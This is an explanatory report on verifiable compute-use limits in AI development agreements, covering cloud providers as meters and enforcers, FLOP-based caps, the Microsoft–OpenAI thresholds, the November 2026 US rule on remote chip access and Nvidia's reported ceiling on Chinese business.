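# Verifiable compute-use limits in AI development agreements

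## What a compute-use limit is and who takes part in it

A compute-use limit is a cap on how much computing an AI developer may do over a stated period, or on how much computing capacity it may hold at once. Developers train and run the largest AI models in data centres that house tens of thousands of specialised chips (AI accelerators), and many rent these chips from a cloud company. A cloud company whose customer has agreed to a limit already measures that customer's use for billing, and can turn the machines off.

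In a hypothetical agreement, a developer seeks a licence to another company's training methods and in return promises that company, the licensor, to use no more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train models over the next twelve months. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, typically one multiplication or addition. The developer owns no data centre and rents 10,000 accelerators from a cloud company, which also joins the agreement. The cloud company agrees to count the developer's use from its own records, stop the machines when the count reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, and restart them only if the licensor consents in writing.

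### The parties

The developer is the customer, and it knows more than any other participant. It has the code and data for every job, knows each job's purpose, and is the only party that knows what it runs on other companies' machines. It also has the strongest reason to understate its compute use, especially when a promising training run is nearly finished and little of its allowance is left.

The provider is the cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers can observe, based on their privacy policies, other public material and conversations with large and small firms. Providers hold billing data, such as what hardware a customer requested and how long the customer kept it, and customers find these records very hard or impossible to alter. Providers also log power consumption and network traffic, and some log how busy each accelerator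 is. They do not normally inspect customers' code or data, and they design their services so that they cannot. A provider therefore knows a good deal about how much computing a customer does but little about its purpose. It can grant, reduce or withdraw access to machines. It also makes money by selling the computing that the limit restricts, which is a reason not to rely entirely on its goodwill.

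The licensor is the beneficiary, the party the limit is meant to benefit. It cannot see the customer's use for itself and learns about it only through reports the contract entitles it to. Its powers are legal. It can claim damages, end the licence or, in this case, refuse to let the machines restart.

Somebody must also confirm that the customer kept the limit. This verifier may be the provider itself, an auditor or a public authority. The provider is the cheapest choice, since it already has the records, but the beneficiary then relies on a company that the customer pays. An auditor is more independent and sees only what the others open to it. It cannot make up for missing records by metering the electricity supply from outside, because power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

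### Amounts, speeds and hours

Two similar abbreviations cause much of the confusion in this field. FLOP counts work done. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a machine can do it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula that a provider would use to get from one to the other:

Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

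Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose each of the 10,000 accelerators has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the customer's jobs run at 40% utilisation. The cluster then does 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second and uses up the allowance of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 1,000 accelerators, the same work would take about 290 days, so the customer would still finish within the year. A limit on speed alone would slow the customer down, but would limit its total compute only to what it could do at that speed in the time available.

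Limits on total compute and limits on computing speed are both useful. Avellar and Grunewald connect totals with thresholds for training runs, and speeds with caps on the capacity that a provider makes available. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), writing about international agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*, also allow for a threshold in either unit, and mention total processing performance, the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, as another option. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both, because a customer might train one model in stages at several providers. Each provider would then see a total below the threshold, but the customer's computing speed would still give some indication of the size of the run.

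Providers bill in a third unit, the accelerator-hour, which is one chip allocated to a customer for one hour, whether the chip is busy or idle. The 29 days above come to about 6.9 million accelerator-hours, which is easy to check against an invoice. Converting that figure to FLOP requires measuring or assuming utilisation. At 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the same accelerator-hours would amount to half as many FLOP.

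### Training and inference

The promise in the example covers training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It leaves out inference, the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Heim and colleagues add two stages: design, in which researchers try out architectures and datasets, and enhancement, in which they refine a trained model with a smaller dataset. The parties to a contract that limits "training" have to decide whether the limit covers each of these two stages.

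The provider has to make the same distinction from the outside. Large training runs are recognisable because they use very many accelerators at a steady rate, with regular traffic between them and little communication with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite research classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But they warn that the researchers mostly generated their own test jobs on a few hardware configurations, that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means a false report to a regulator, and that a customer could disguise its jobs.

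A cruder method, which avoids having to classify workloads, is for a provider to cap the total compute a customer uses with it. No single job there can use more than that total, so the cap also limits training. The drawback for the customer is that every query its users send to a finished model counts against the same cap.

### Control plane and data plane

The data plane consists of the machines and networks that run the customer's programs, and the control plane consists of the systems that create, allocate, limit and stop those machines. If the customer's engineers write a counter into their training program that halts it at 10²⁵ FLOP, the counter is in the data plane, and the same engineers can delete it. If the provider's allocation system, which is in the control plane, blocks a request for more machines, the customer's program cannot override the block.

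Cloud customers can, however, change some things in the control plane. They administer their own accounts, start and stop machines, and change many of the settings, including limits they have set for themselves. The beneficiary therefore needs to know who has permission to change the setting that stops the machines.

### Four arrangements, from weakest to strongest

That question of permission separates four arrangements that people might all describe as a compute limit.

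| Arrangement | What happens at 10²⁵ FLOP | Who can let use continue |
|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | Nothing happens to the machines | The customer |
| Alert | A warning goes out and the machines keep running | The customer |
| Cap that the customer can change | The machines stop | The customer, by raising the cap |
| Cap that only another party can change | The machines stop | The provider, the beneficiary or the verifier, as the contract provides |

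If a compute-use limit is only a promise, the beneficiary has to rely on the customer's own report of how much compute it used. If the customer exceeds the limit, the beneficiary may not find out until after the model has been trained, if at all. A court can award damages for the breach, but it cannot undo what the developer learned by training the model.

An alert sent only to the customer does little more than stop the customer from claiming ignorance. If the provider also alerts the beneficiary when use reaches 80% of the limit, the beneficiary has time to ask questions. At the rate in the example, the remaining 20% lasts just under six days.

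A cap that the customer can change does stop machines, and it protects well against accidents, such as a job that someone forgot to end or a run whose size an engineer misjudged. It gives almost no protection against a deliberate breach, because an executive who wants to finish the run can have an administrator raise the cap. The beneficiary may still gain something if the provider logs the change and shares the log, since that makes the breach easier to prove.

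In the opening case, only another party can change the cap, so the customer cannot exceed it on these machines unless someone else cooperates or the provider's systems fail. How well this protects the beneficiary depends on whose cooperation is needed. If the provider may lift the cap whenever the customer asks, the beneficiary gains only a delay and a record. The licensor in the example holds a veto for that reason. Even with the veto, the cap covers only one provider's machines, and the customer could open an account elsewhere. The cap also carries a risk that weaker arrangements don't, because a hard stop at the wrong moment can take down a service that the customer's own users depend on. Customers will therefore bargain over exactly what the provider switches off.

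### Why rented compute offers a point of control

Heim and Egan (2023) compare exporting chips with selling cloud computing in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs export controls. An exporter cannot influence or halt a chip's use once the chip has left the country. A cloud company supplies computing power continuously, so it can restrict or shut off that supply at any time. It also already measures each customer's use for billing.

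Heim and Egan already wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of customers above a compute threshold and to impose controls where they found a risk to national security. In 2024 Heim, Fist and colleagues developed such ideas into a broader proposal in which cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. They compared providers with banks, which check identities and block illicit payments, and with airlines, which keep passenger records and deny boarding. They gave providers four roles: securers, who protect models and data from theft; record keepers, who retain data on who used how much compute; verifiers, who check customers' statements against those data; and enforcers, who restrict or withdraw access when a customer breaks the rules. An enforcer can stop one job, reduce the number of machines or impose a fine before resorting to a full shutdown.

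The paper judged that record keeping was highly feasible for providers at the time, as was withdrawing service from a whole account, which it noted providers widely do. Acting against one particular model was harder, because a provider cannot tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data. A contract clause that caps an account's total compute use therefore relies on powers that providers already exercise, whereas a clause that caps the compute for one named model requires knowledge that they normally lack.

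Heim and colleagues wrote for regulators and offered a conceptual model, not a finished policy. Their case study was Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a private agreement, the beneficiary takes the role they gave the state. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the beneficiary can't impose the same duty on every provider in a jurisdiction, as a government can.

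Heim and colleagues acknowledged that some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with firms that do, and they wanted regulators to count this internal use in the same way as rented use. A contractual cap that the provider controls offers much less assurance if the provider is the customer's parent company or largest shareholder, so the beneficiary then has good reason to insist on an outside verifier.

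### Who wants such limits

Some of the demand for compute-use limits comes from companies that share technology. A licensor may let a partner build on its methods but still want to limit the size of what the partner builds. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it and Microsoft tied compute thresholds to certain uses of OpenAI's technology.

Export-control authorities may also come to set compute-use limits. Avellar and Grunewald report that, as of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, although Congress was considering a bill on remote access. They describe a condition that the Bureau of Industry and Security could attach to chip exports, under which a foreign cloud company that buys American chips would have to keep the FLOP it supplies to non-US customers below a set amount. To check compliance, they propose audits in which providers would add up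 each customer's compute and report it twice a year. Both the condition and the audits are hypothetical. They rate the audits as moderately effective and say that a sophisticated actor could get around them. Half-yearly reports could also reveal an excess months after it happened, a delay that a cap in the provider's systems would avoid.

The most public demand in 2026 came from people who build AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, some 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, not an immediate pause. Their expectations differed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form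 the tools should take, and that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the general aim to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His plan, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, includes outside evaluators inside each company and coordinated limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The July signatories did not ask for compute limits by name, and such limits are only one candidate for the tools they had in mind. *AI Verification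 is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification equipment and so has a commercial interest in the matter, comes closest to describing one in its list of claims that a developer might have to prove. The first is that certain compute serves only inference, which amounts to a training limit of zero on those machines.

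## Compute limits already found in contracts and rules

No published contract appears to combine all the parts of the opening example, in which a cloud company counts the customer's use, stops the machines at an agreed total and needs the licensor's consent to restart them. Some of those parts already exist. Microsoft accepted compute limits in its agreements with OpenAI. Since November 2026 the US government has required a licence for advanced chips that go to data centres renting large amounts of capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reportedly restricts how much Chinese business its cloud partners take on.

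These precedents can be compared by what the parties count, the scope over which they add it up, who measures it, who can lift the limit, and what happens after a breach. The table summarizes these points for the two best-documented cases.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | US rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | "Compute", in an undisclosed unit | Chip capacity, in total processing performance (TPP) |
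| Scope | Microsoft models that use OpenAI's intellectual property | Capacity open to companies from China and other listed countries at one data centre or a linked group |
| Who measures | Undisclosed | Chip suppliers and data centres, through customer checks |
| Who can lift the limit | The two companies, by agreement | The US government, by granting a licence |
| What follows a breach | Undisclosed | Export-control enforcement and possible loss of future chip supplies |

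### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner and investor since 2019 and holds rights to use its technology. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that an earlier version of the companies' agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. It also capped the size of model Microsoft could train. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI unit, called this a big limitation for a company of Microsoft's scale, so the cap seems to have affected what his team could build.

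It is less clear what the cap measured. Goldman and Kahn write that the companies used FLOPS, which they define as calculations per second, but then call this a rough approximation of the cumulative computing used to train a model. These are different quantities. A cap on speed, set at the rate of the cluster in the opening example, would still let the cluster's owner do more than twelve times 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Since the cap applied to the size of a model, it more likely referred to total training compute. Even then, it would have applied to each model separately, so Microsoft could have trained any number of models just below it.

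OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. However, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI existed, compute thresholds would apply to the resulting models. OpenAI described the thresholds as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today", but gave no figure or unit. The size of a system might mean the number or speed of the chips in a cluster, or the total computing used to train a model.

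If the thresholds are fixed numbers, they will restrict Microsoft more as developers build larger clusters. A threshold far above the largest training runs of 2025 would not have restricted Microsoft when it signed, but could do so later. If the parties instead tied the thresholds to the size of current leading models, the thresholds would rise with the industry and might never restrict Microsoft.

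The limit covers a Microsoft model only if the model uses OpenAI's intellectual property. Metering compute can't show this, so somebody has to decide. That may be easy if Microsoft starts from an OpenAI model and trains it further. It is harder if Microsoft's engineers have studied OpenAI's confidential research methods and then train a new model from scratch. The agreement gives Microsoft access to both, with rights to models and products until 2032 and to research methods until 2030 at the latest. Microsoft therefore has a reason to keep its own projects separate from OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI has a reason to dispute that they are separate.

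OpenAI's announcement names nobody who would measure Microsoft's compute. The independent expert panel it provides for would verify a declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, not Microsoft's compute use. Microsoft owns the data centres, so it would be metering itself unless the full contract gives someone else access to its records, whereas in the opening example the provider meters the customer. It would also be awkward for OpenAI to insist on outside measurement, because Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI committed in the same agreement to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

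The thresholds apply only before AGI "is declared". OpenAI makes that declaration and the panel then verifies it, but the announcement doesn't make entirely clear which step ends the thresholds. The two companies can also change the limit whenever both agree, which is how Microsoft got out of the earlier cap. The company that a limit protects may agree under pressure if it depends on the other for money or computing power. OpenAI announced no remedy for a breach. On the public terms, the thresholds are a bare promise, the weakest of the four arrangements in the previous section, though the confidential contract may contain audit rights or penalties.

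The October announcement by Microsoft and OpenAI is good evidence that two large companies thought a compute limit was worth writing into a contract. They renegotiated again in April 2026, so the limit may no longer apply to Microsoft.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

The gap in US export rules that Avellar and Grunewald described in July 2026 lasted until 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Its main provision on rented computing is a new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24.

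Under that section, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they are going to a data centre that serves certain customers on a large scale. Those customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The licence requirement applies when the data centre gives such companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

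Aggregate TPP is the sum of the processing performance of the advanced chips in question. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that 12,000,000 TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Because TPP measures speed, the threshold applies to capacity and has no time period. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s can run them continuously for years without reaching it, and in ten months could do as much total computing as a company that rents 7,000 H100s for one month. The threshold counts every chip a customer can access, including idle ones.

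The condition that Avellar and Grunewald had imagined would instead have limited the FLOP that a foreign cloud company supplies. Capacity is easier to establish than FLOP supplied, because a data centre can check the rental contract for the number and type of chips it has promised a tenant, without estimating how busy they were.

### Adding up capacity across sites and customers

The 12,000,000 TPP can accumulate at one data centre or across "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot split a Chinese tenant's chips between two buildings, run them as one cluster and count each building separately. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the links may be digital, so a cloud company may have to count distant sites together. Morrison Foerster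 advise operators with several sites to check whether this applies to them, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese and other listed customers from the rest.

Data centres without such links do not appear to count together. A Chinese company that rented 10,000,000 TPP from each of three unconnected operators would have 30,000,000 TPP but still fall short of the threshold at each one. An earlier US rule would have been stricter in this respect, although it covered purchases, not rentals. Under the small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the November rule formally withdraws, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have let a single recipient receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year. That limit would have counted shipments from all exporters together, even if they passed through several intermediaries.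 The government never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how well suppliers would have kept a joint count.

Lawyers also give different accounts of how to add up customers' access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive at a data centre, which suggests one total for all of them. The National Law Review (2026) describes access for "a company", which suggests a separate total for each. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 7,000,000 TPP at the same site, they exceed the threshold together on the first reading, but each is well under it on the second. The Bureau's introduction uses "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another. Until the Bureau clarifies the point, a cautious operator would add all such customers together.

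Summaries of the rule differ even on which customers it covers. In Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers entities "located in" China or another listed country and entities owned or controlled by people there. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a narrower licence requirement, which applies if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. Both descriptions cover a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, but only Jones Day's covers the Shanghai office of a French company or a firm headquartered in London that a Chinese investor controls personally. The wider reading may come from the Bureau's description of the checks that companies must make on their customers, which mentions direct and indirect ownership or control. A supplier may therefore have to ask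 about ownership even where ownership alone would not trigger the licence requirement.

According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a Chinese company. This stops a Chinese developer from avoiding the rule by hiring a foreign firm to rent the chips and run the training. But it requires a data centre to know whom its customer is working for, and a cloud company's records do not normally include that.

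### Customer checks and later changes of use

The rule relies on customer checks rather than metering. According to the National Law Review, the chip supplier must obtain and keep records of the checks that the foreign data centre makes on its customers, including whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping. An unresolved refusal creates a presumption that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, so the supplier cannot protect itself by failing to ask. In US export law, "knowledge" also includes awareness that something is highly probable.

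These checks rely on customers' statements, so a data centre can conceal a tenant, and a tenant can conceal its parent company. The supplier still has some leverage, because a data centre has to satisfy the supplier again each time it orders more chips.

The duty also continues after delivery. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 5,000 chips for Norwegian customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Although the chips have not moved, the Bureau treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a licence first. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even if they had no part in importing it, and that data centres run by US companies are not exempt. For unlicensed shipments since 19 November, suppliers must warn the recipient about this duty, so a later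 operator will find it harder to claim ignorance.

The Bureau went further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, requiring a licence for advanced chips whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports giving the product, its TPP, the quantity and the parties to each transaction. The government therefore receives figures on the capacity delivered, but not on how much of it each tenant later rents.

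### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies when the Bureau published the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough, and the Bureau reviews applications case by case. If the review is slow, an operator that applied in good time could still have to choose between dropping a customer and risking its supply of chips.

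WilmerHale finds two gaps in this provision. The Bureau does not say which existing prohibition the licence would lift for the data centre, and it does not specifically define the "significant" computing power that brings an existing service under the duty, although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. These gaps are serious defects in a deadline because a company needs to know what it must stop doing if no licence arrives, and unspecified future restrictions make it hard to weigh stopping against carrying on.

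Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank products, services or content for their users, are exempt. The Bureau considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for such ranking, filtering or suggesting, and it may not generate new content. The data centre may not provide computing for anything else. A company that relies on the exemption must also file a report with the Bureau.

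Unlike the threshold, this exemption depends on what the chips are used for. A large recommender system and a language model can run on the same hardware, and a tenant could switch from one to the other overnight. Heim and colleagues found that providers do not normally inspect customers' code or data, so a data centre that uses the exemption will often rely on the tenant's word. The parties to a private contract would have the same problem if they exempted a favoured purpose from a compute cap.

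### What happens at the threshold

Under Section 744.24, a data centre must have a licence once a Chinese tenant's capacity passes 12,000,000 TPP. If the data centre ignores the requirement, the chips keep running, so the rule does not create a cap in the sense of the opening example. It resembles that example only in that the data centre and its tenant cannot lawfully agree to a higher limit without the US government's permission.

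A data centre could build its own cap to comply. If its allocation system limited listed customers to, say, 11,000,000 TPP in total, no salesperson could accidentally take the company over the threshold. The rule does not require such a control or give the government power to operate one remotely.

Enforcement comes after a violation and depends on discovering it. Besides restricting the data centre itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it may act against countries that tolerate evasion by limiting their imports into the United States, requiring new licences for chips, or adding foreign companies involved to the Entity List, its register of parties under special export restrictions. These threats matter more to a data centre that needs each new generation of American chips than to one that has already bought all the hardware it wants.

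### The dispute over the Bureau's authority

US export law traditionally controls goods, software and technology. Under the Bureau's earlier guidance, supplying computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations because the provider ships none of these to its customer. WilmerHale read the new rule as a significant exception to that guidance and an apparent expansion of the Bureau's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The firm adds that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over cloud access, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power. Congress has not passed the bill.

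The Bureau presents the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". Its legal argument is based on the hardware. The rule requires a licence to move a chip or change its use, and it covers computing services only as a use of the chip. That argument looks strongest for new exports from the United States, where a seller asks permission to send goods abroad for a stated purpose. It is weaker for a foreign operator that lawfully imported its chips years ago and only wants to keep an existing customer. The 90-day duty applies to such operators, so it is a likely target if anyone challenges the rule in court.

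A second dispute is over whether some past rentals of computing were lawful. In October 2023 the Bureau barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, and it now maintains that this rule already covered some rentals. WilmerHale report that, in the Bureau's view, the rule applies when a Chinese company buys the chips or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing. The Bureau adds that companies that broke the rule should report themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive prohibition, since the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing as a service and companies had built data centres in South-East Asia on the understanding that such rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's statements about past deployments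 "significant but contestable".

The critics have the stronger argument on the public record. The Bureau would have had less reason to seek a new statute if the 2023 rule had plainly covered rented computing, and Avellar and Grunewald found in July 2026 that US rules did not directly regulate cloud access. But the Bureau's claim is narrower than the mockery suggests, because it concerns data centres that mainly serve one Chinese company, not every rental to a Chinese customer.

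The rule's origins have added to the doubts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the remote access bill or a similar one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push that month for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill. Unless Congress or a court resolves the matter, data centres have to treat the rule as binding, though parts of it may not last.

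### Nvidia's reported ceiling

A chip maker can also set limits by contract or by choosing whom to supply. According to an unconfirmed report, Nvidia caps Chinese business at 49% for its cloud partners, which buy its chips and rent them out.

The 49% ceiling may be connected to the older export rule. A data centre that kept its Chinese business at 49% of total computing could not have a Chinese company as its majority user, so it would stay just below the 50% line that the Bureau now applies to past rentals. If so, the ceiling would serve more to protect Nvidia from liability than to restrain AI development. But the match is exact only if "business" means computing. If it means revenue, a partner that charged Chinese customers less per chip than others could earn 49% of its income from them while renting them well over half of its chips.

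A percentage ceiling also doesn't fix the amount of computing. A partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the number at which § 744.24 begins to apply if those customers are counted together. If it bought another 10,000, it could double its Chinese business and stay within the ceiling. To check compliance, Nvidia would need its partners' customer lists and either their revenue or their allocation records. Its most obvious sanction would be to stop selling them chips. Nvidia could also relax the ceiling itself, and it earns money from every chip its partners buy to serve Chinese demand.

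## Choosing the quantity to limit

The limits in the previous section apply to different quantities, from chip capacity to a share of a cloud company's business. The choice matters because a customer can stay within a limit on one quantity while greatly increasing another. For instance, a developer that promises to spend at most $20 million on computing can do twice as much of it if prices halve.

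Parties can realistically limit total work in FLOP, speed in FLOP/s, accelerator-hours or spending. To compare these options, suppose a developer rents 20,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, each with a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and runs them at 40% utilisation under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Who can observe each term

The formula introduced earlier multiplies peak FLOP/s per chip, utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips. At full speed, the 20,000 chips would do 1.98 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every second. At 40% utilisation, they do 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second, or about 6.8 × 10²³ a day. They reach the cap after about 14.6 days, when the customer has used about 7 million accelerator-hours.

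Anyone who knows the chip model can look up its peak speed. The provider's billing records give the number of chips and the billed time, which can include idle time. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours, and reserved machines in units from days to months. A reserved chip may be idle for part of the billed time.

Utilisation is the hardest term to establish. The customer can calculate it from its training logs because it knows the size of its model and how much data it processes per second. The provider has to infer it. Accelerators contain counters that record executed instructions, but Heim and colleagues note that a provider may need the chip vendor's software to read them. Power draw offers another estimate, though it does not rise in proportion to performance. The "busy" percentage on a monitoring dashboard is a poor substitute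 because it often shows only how much of the time a chip was running any program, so a chip can be busy all day while achieving 40% of its peak speed. A customer could also alter its jobs to distort some of these measurements, though this would probably slow its work.

The published peak speed is the only part of this that the beneficiary can observe directly. If the cap depends on measured utilisation, the beneficiary relies on a figure that the customer can influence and the provider may only be able to estimate.

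### Counting at peak

The parties can avoid that dependence by counting every allocated chip as if it ran at its peak speed the whole time. The provider then needs only its billing records and the chip's data sheet. Since no chip can exceed its peak, the customer can't have done more work than the count shows, as long as the parties used the right peak figure.

This method overstates how much computation the cluster has done. In the running example, the count reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 5.9 days, but the cluster has done only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, so the customer loses 60% of its allowance.

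The parties could compensate by raising the cap to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP counted at peak, which gives the customer its 14.6 days back. The agreement would still rely on the 40% figure, but the parties would settle it during negotiations and nobody would have to measure it afterwards. The remaining risk is that the customer's engineers improve utilisation. At 50%, they could do 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP of real work before the machines stop. A beneficiary that cannot accept this could insist on assuming 50%, which would put the cap at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP counted at peak, but a customer that only achieved 40% would then get 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of real work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar method for audits, in which the provider multiplies billed accelerator-hours by a default utilisation if it cannot measure the real one.

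### Speed, hours and money

A provider can enforce a speed limit before any computing takes place by refusing to allocate more chips, and it doesn't need to know how heavily the chips are used. But the total computation a speed limit allows grows with time, as the US threshold of 12,000,000 TPP illustrates.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 that does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. At that rate, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to about 758 H100s, close to the earlier estimate of 750. Similarly, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each.

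At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s do about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which is almost the whole cap in the running case, and 1.9 × 10²⁵ in two years. A beneficiary that wants to limit the total therefore has to add a time limit. Under a limit of 12,000,000 TPP for twelve months, the customer could not exceed 2.4 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations even at full utilisation. The customer would lose some flexibility, because it could not rent 20,000 chips for two weeks, although the total work would be about the same as 758 chips do in a year.

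Accelerator-hours do not reflect chip speed. If the customer replaced its H100s with chips twice as fast and kept utilisation at 40%, the same 7 million hours would yield 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parties can correct for this by weighting each hour by the chip's peak speed, which turns the measure into FLOP counted at peak.

Money is the most familiar measure of computing, but also the loosest. At an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP in the running case costs about $14 million. If the price fell to $1, the same budget would pay for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider and the customer also set the price between themselves, so a discount or free credits would let the customer use more computing under the same spending cap without the beneficiary's consent. Cloud bills also include storage and networking, so total spending doesn't measure computing alone. Invoices are still useful as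 a check on the provider's other records.

| Quantity | What the provider must know | What the customer can increase without using more of its allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP, with measured utilisation | Chips, time and utilisation | Capability per FLOP |
| Total FLOP, counted at peak | Chips and time | Utilisation and capability per FLOP |
| Speed, in FLOP/s or TPP | Chips | Running time, utilisation and capability per FLOP |
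| Accelerator-hours | Chips and time | Chip speed, utilisation and capability per FLOP |
| Money | Prices and invoices | Computing per dollar, utilisation and capability per FLOP |

FLOP counted at peak is the best of these quantities for a cap that a provider can enforce without the customer's help. A speed limit is a useful addition because it gives the other parties more time to react before the customer reaches the cap.

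### Number formats, sparsity and new chips

A chip's peak speed depends on the kind of number it works with. Developers often train models with 16-bit numbers, but they can do some or all of the work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. An H100 handles 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the example cluster switched entirely to 8-bit operations and still achieved 40% of the higher peak, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 7.3 days.

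Switching to a number format with half the bit length can double a chip's speed. A cap that counts all operations equally handles this change sensibly, because training a given model takes about the same number of operations in either format. A cap in accelerator-hours would let the customer train with twice as many operations after the switch. So would a limit on total processing performance (TPP) over a fixed period, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, and the doubled speed and halved length cancel out.

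The switch also creates a problem for counting at peak, because a count based on the 16-bit peak would be too low for a customer that achieved more than half of the 8-bit peak. The provider usually cannot tell which format the customer's code uses, so it is safest to count at the chip's highest peak in any format. But that would overstate the operations of a customer that works in 16 bits even more. At the H100's 8-bit peak, the count in the running case would reach 10²⁵ in 2.9 days, and the parties would have to raise the cap again to compensate.

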